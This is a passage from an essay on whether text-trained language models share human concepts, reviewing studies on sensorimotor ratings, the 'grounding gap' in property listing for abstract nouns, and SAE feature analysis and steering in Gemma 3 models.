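Two accounts of what gives a concept its content differ on the fourth premise. According to *conceptual role semantics*, a concept's content depends on its relations to other concepts and its role in thinking, so "bachelor" means what it does because of its links to "man" and "unmarried". A model could learn such links from text, and Ningyu Xu and colleagues present their similarity results as evidence that models do.

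Theories of *grounded cognition* hold that experience is part of a concept's content. In the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's version, understanding "flower" involves partly re-enacting what it is like to see, touch and smell one. If this is right, a model trained only on text lacks part of the concept, and learning more links between words cannot supply it.

Some studies find that people born blind have colour concepts that resemble those of sighted people. Others find that they learn about colour mainly by inference, and that their knowledge differs markedly from sighted people's. Few would conclude from these differences that a blind person has no concept of red. Lacking a sense may change a concept without removing it, so we should ask how much of the human content a model is missing.

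In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Seven scales covered general properties such as pleasantness and size, six covered the senses, and five covered actions with parts of the body. For each model and scale, they tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table shows how often they did not find lower agreement.

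| Scales | GPT-4 | The other three models together |
|---|---|---|
| General properties | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Body movements | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Text may describe movement less often than it describes colours or smells, or understanding movement may depend more on having a body. Training on images seemed to help, because GPT-4's largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on the scales most closely related to vision. But the two models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI has published few details of their training.

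### The grounding gap

All those ratings came from direct questions. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) studied how models respond to a word when the prompt doesn't name a scale. It used *property listing*, a method in which psychologists give people a word and ask what comes to mind. Each of 21 models listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, ten times. The prompt asked for spontaneous answers and gave one example, the word "sympathy" with the answers "hug, friends, joy, sun".

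Another model sorted the answers into four categories. In the example, "hug" is sensorimotor, "friends" is social, "joy" is an internal state and "sun" is a verbal association. A verbal association here is either a word linked to the noun by theme or symbol, or another abstract idea. For each category, the researchers correlated its share of the tested model's answers with its share of people's answers across the 293 nouns, then averaged the four correlations.

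| | Internal states and emotions | Verbal associations | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 0.38. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

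The ceiling may be too high, since the researchers estimated it from summary data and only ten people had responded to each noun. The nouns were also German, while the models worked with English translations. Neither problem can explain the whole gap, because a second experiment in English, with about 30 people per word, gave much the same result. Models had to write five clues that would help someone guess a word. On 235 abstract words, the best correlation was 0.37, against a ceiling of 0.92 calculated from individual responses. Llama 3.1 70B, which did best in the first experiment, scored only 0.24, so small differences between models probably mean little.

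Chlapanis and colleagues consider the gap specific to abstract concepts, but their figures for concrete words make this doubtful. Correlations for concrete words were higher, at 0.36 to 0.53, yet still well below the ceiling, which was again 0.92.

The researchers also tried several ways of closing the gap. When three leading models listed up to 12 properties instead of four, their share of internal states was still at most about half the human share. Asking for the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude's score to 0.34. Asking the models to draw on personal memories lowered all three scores. The results barely changed when human coders sorted the answers instead of a model.

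Assistant training seems to widen the gap. Given the same prompt, Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 without this training and 0.36 with it. For Gemma 3 4B, the scores were 0.41 and 0.37. Both versions without assistant training also mentioned internal states more often. However, such models need extra examples to follow the task, and the choice of examples affected their answers.

The models did much better at explicit ratings. They rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions by scoring their agreement from 1 to 7 with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average correlation with people, at 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.87. Larger models usually did better, unlike in property listing.

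The ratings from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correlated with people's at 0.85–0.88 on sensory dimensions, but at only 0.12–0.43 on movement. The sensory shortfall found in the 2025 study has therefore mostly gone, at least in ratings, but the models' lack of a body still shows in movement. Training on images may not explain the sensory improvement. In two sizes of Qwen3, the text-only model's ratings were closer to people's than those of the version that also takes images, though the versions may differ in other ways.

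### Matching features in Gemma 3

Models could give good ratings by repeating what people write about words, without using the same information when they list properties. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore looked for this information in the SAE features of two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. For each of 425 nouns, they had another model write ten riddle-like sentences ending in that noun. They then removed the noun and recorded which features were active just before the gap. A feature became a candidate if it was typically active for at least five nouns of one kind, such as social nouns.

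The researchers then gave the Gemma models property-listing prompts for the 751 rated nouns. For most dimensions, the best feature's activation correlated with human ratings at 0.6–0.8, in some cases more strongly than the model's own ratings did. The matches were weaker for space, quantity and time.

Picking the best of many features inflates such figures, but probably not by much. With 751 nouns, even the best of several thousand random features would rarely exceed 0.15.

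But the features only roughly match the dimensions. One that tracked a sensory dimension responds mainly to food, and one that tracked time responds to advantages and setbacks.

Steering the smaller model with the best features had the expected effects. The social feature raised the share of social properties by 14.7 percentage points, the internal-state feature raised the share of internal states by 9.4 points, and the sensory and movement features each raised the share of sensorimotor properties by about 5 points. The researchers treat this only as a check on the features, since forcing a feature to be active doesn't show how the model normally uses it. They call the whole SAE analysis exploratory because both models come from one family.

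### Why the studies can all be right

Suppose a person lists "stress, calendar, boss, relief" for the word "deadline", while a model lists "time limit, schedule, project, urgency". Asked how strongly a deadline relates to emotion, both might answer 5 out of 7, and both might treat a deadline as more like an exam than a holiday. The model's *spontaneous associations* would then differ from the person's, but its *explicit ratings* and *internal similarity* would match.

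The large studies also measure different things. Property listing measures which associations a model produces first, so it can miss something the model has learned, such as that deadlines are stressful. A rating question names the dimension, so the model only has to retrieve the answer. The *PNAS* study compared representations directly, and these can be arranged in a human-like way even if the model doesn't use that arrangement when it writes.

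Chlapanis and colleagues compared listing and rating on the 93 nouns and three categories the tasks shared. On average, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling in rating but only 32% in listing, so differences in the words tested can't explain the contrast. The comparison with the *PNAS* study is less direct, because that study used physical objects and models without assistant training. Both choices probably helped the models. In property listing, scores were also higher for concrete words and for untuned models, but they still fell far short of the human ceiling.

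The grounding gap matters for the fourth premise even if experience isn't part of a concept's content, because under conceptual role semantics the thoughts a concept leads to are plausibly part of its role. But different associations don't always mean different concepts. A surgeon and a patient associate different things with "operation" but can agree on what counts as one. For an idea like justice, people disagree even about what counts as an example, so there may be no single human concept for the model's to match.

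A more useful test would check whether the missing associations affect what a model does when they matter but the prompt doesn't mention them. Researchers could ask people and models, without mentioning grief or feelings, to plan the next week for a small team whose manager has just died. If a model rates grief as highly emotional but plans an ordinary week, it has information about grief that it did not use in the plan. Researchers could then strengthen the model's internal-state feature and check whether the new plan leaves room for the funeral and for people who can't work yet.
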